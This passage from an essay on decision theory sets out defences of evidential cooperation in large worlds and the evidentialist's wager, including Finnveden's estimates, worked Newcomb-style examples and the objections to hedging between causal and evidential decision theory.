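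Nguyen and Aldred answer the worry about correlation by arguing that reasoning probably converges. If there is one objectively correct way to reason, agents with all kinds of values should tend towards it, and if there isn't, successful agents should tend to reason in ways that work. They acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how the two correlations compare. They take no joint position, though Nguyen thinks the ratio is good enough for ECL to matter.

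The defenders can also draw on Oesterheld's claim that an agent who acts for a certain reason learns nothing about agents who don't recognise that reason. Someone who helps strangers because of ECL learns nothing about the many allies who have never heard of it, so she needn't count their work as lost. She only has to compare allies who think about ECL with strangers who think about it, and these two groups may differ less in how they reason than allies and strangers in general do. A critic can reply that even among people who have read the same arguments for ECL, values may influence who acts on them.

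In reply to Buhler's worry about knowledge, the defenders recommend actions that don't depend on anyone's exact values. Oesterheld suggests promoting moral reflection, pluralism and ordinary cooperation. Nguyen and Aldred think it may be important to make advanced AI systems cooperative towards other value systems. Finnveden adds in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) that people should care less about which side wins a struggle between two sets of universe-wide values. These proposals require less knowledge than Buhler demands, but they still require an agent's links with strangers to be strong enough compared with her links to allies.

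In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tries to quantify this. He assumes that values can overlap, and he lets f be the average worth, by our values, of a benefit to a random civilisation's values, where the same benefit to our own values is worth 1. He gives a 1/3 chance that we end up with simple values, and he thinks a third of evolved civilisations would share them. Otherwise he expects our values to be complex, and he counts benefits to other civilisations at 10% of the same benefits to our own values. These guesses make f about 0.18.

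ECL raises this figure to

f + (1 − f) × r

where r is our influence on civilisations that don't share our values, as a fraction of our influence on those that do. Finnveden says he feels "pretty clueless" about r and guesses 1/3. With that guess, a benefit to a random civilisation is worth about 0.45 instead of 0.18, or 2.5 times as much. He suspects that on further thought he would put the increase somewhere between 1.5 and 10 times. Civilisations we have no influence on drop out of the formula. If DiGiovanni is right that r is small, ECL adds little to whatever concern we already have for others' values.

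But a small r doesn't always make ECL irrelevant, since the benefits may be large. In Oesterheld's example about suffering and art, help is worth a hundred times what the helper gives up. If the two groups are equally large, the agent should then help the strangers even if she is fifty times as correlated with her allies as with them. DiGiovanni's conclusion therefore depends on how much help is worth relative to what the helper gives up, as well as on how agents correlate. Both are hard to estimate, and nobody can check the correlations by observing distant agents.

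ECL also offers nothing to agents who care only about what happens near them. When a reader of Nguyen and Aldred's introduction suggested that many sceptics simply don't care much about distant events, a co-author agreed that this would limit how much ECL matters to those sceptics.

### The evidentialist's wager

In response to this uncertainty, some defenders argue that people should act as if they were correlated with many agents who aren't exact copies of them, because more depends on their choices if they are. Finnveden cites Treutlein for this argument. A reader objected that these agents might still share one's values, in which case the argument gives no reason to promote anyone else's values.

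In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues propose a more general bet, about which decision theory to follow. They begin with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. As in the original problem, a causal theorist takes both boxes and an evidentialist takes only box B.

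The wager has three premises. First, intelligent and well-informed people disagree about decision theory, so even someone who favours CDT should give EDT some credence. Second, the universe is probably very big and contains many agents like her who face similar problems, which raises the stakes according to EDT but not according to CDT. Third, an agent who is unsure which theory is right should hedge by giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. If all three are true, an altruist should typically do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be correct.

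The following figures, which aren't from the paper, show how strong the effect can be. If the predictor is perfect, taking one box rather than two saves nine more lives according to evidential decision theory (EDT) and one fewer according to causal decision theory. An agent who weights these numbers by her credences in the two theories takes one box if her credence in EDT is above 10%. Now suppose that a million distant agents face the same choice, and that each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does than if she doesn't. If she takes one box, she should expect 10,000 more of them to do the same, each saving nine more people. The stakes rise to 90,009 lives according to EDT and stay at one according to causal decision theory, so she takes one box if her credence in EDT is above about 1 in 90,000.

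MacAskill and colleagues give several arguments for hedging. In one of their cases, box A is known to be empty, and box B contains $1,000,000 if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B. CDT is indifferent between taking only box B and taking both boxes, while EDT values taking only box B at $980,000 more. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT loses nothing by CDT's standards if she takes only box B, so it seems clear that she should.

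In another of the paper's examples, a book arrives from the year 10,000 with a conclusive proof of the correct decision theory. The agent can read it for $5 before deciding about the medicine. Both EDT and CDT imply that she should save her money and act at once, because neither allows for doubt about which theory is correct. Yet with lives at stake, refusing to pay seems reckless. A study that shares several authors with the paper found that people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

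"The Evidentialist's Wager" extends the wager to people who are unsure whether to follow CDT or FDT, since FDT also takes some non-causal correlations into account. Similar reasoning applies to someone unsure between the evidentialist and logi-causalist views of ECL. In the two-group example with a billion agents in each group and gaps of 0.25 and 0.6, an evidentialist expects helping the other group to gain 150 million units for her own values. A logi-causalist who counts only exact copies expects to lose 1 unit for herself and 1 for each copy, because the copies will also help the other group. With a thousand copies, the loss is about 1,000 units, so any credence above about 1 in 150,000 in the evidentialist view favours helping.

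But if the gaps are 0.15 and 0.6, the evidentialist expects a loss of 150 million units, and both views count against helping. If the agent thinks the two pairs of gaps are equally likely, the gain and loss cancel, and the evidentialist view gives her no reason either way. So the wager can give an agent who is unsure about decision theory a reason to take weak correlations seriously, without giving her any reason to think they favour strangers over allies.

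The wager faces several objections. Opponents of hedging, for example, say that an agent should do whatever the correct decision theory recommends, even if she doesn't know which theory that is. MacAskill and colleagues think their arguments make hedging worth taking seriously, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

The wager also requires a way to compare the stakes under different theories. The example above assumed that a life counts equally in a causal and an evidential calculation, but the two theories measure different things, and neither contains a rule for converting one measure into the other. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the wager needs such a comparison and propose one.

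Another worry is that a theory the agent thinks is almost certainly false could determine what she does. MacAskill and colleagues state their premise only for cases where her credences in the two theories "aren't very different". The credence of 1 in 90,000 falls well outside those cases. But once an agent multiplies credences by stakes, it is hard to say how low a credence must be before she should ignore the theory.

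A selfish agent can ignore the wager, since she gains nothing if distant people save more lives. An altruist needs some reason to think that enough correlated agents face similar problems. MacAskill and colleagues note that there could be very many of them if the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply. But if infinitely many of these agents take one box and infinitely many take both, the total number of lives saved is infinite whatever the agent does. She then can't compare her options by adding up lives, and needs another way to show that more is at stake for EDT.
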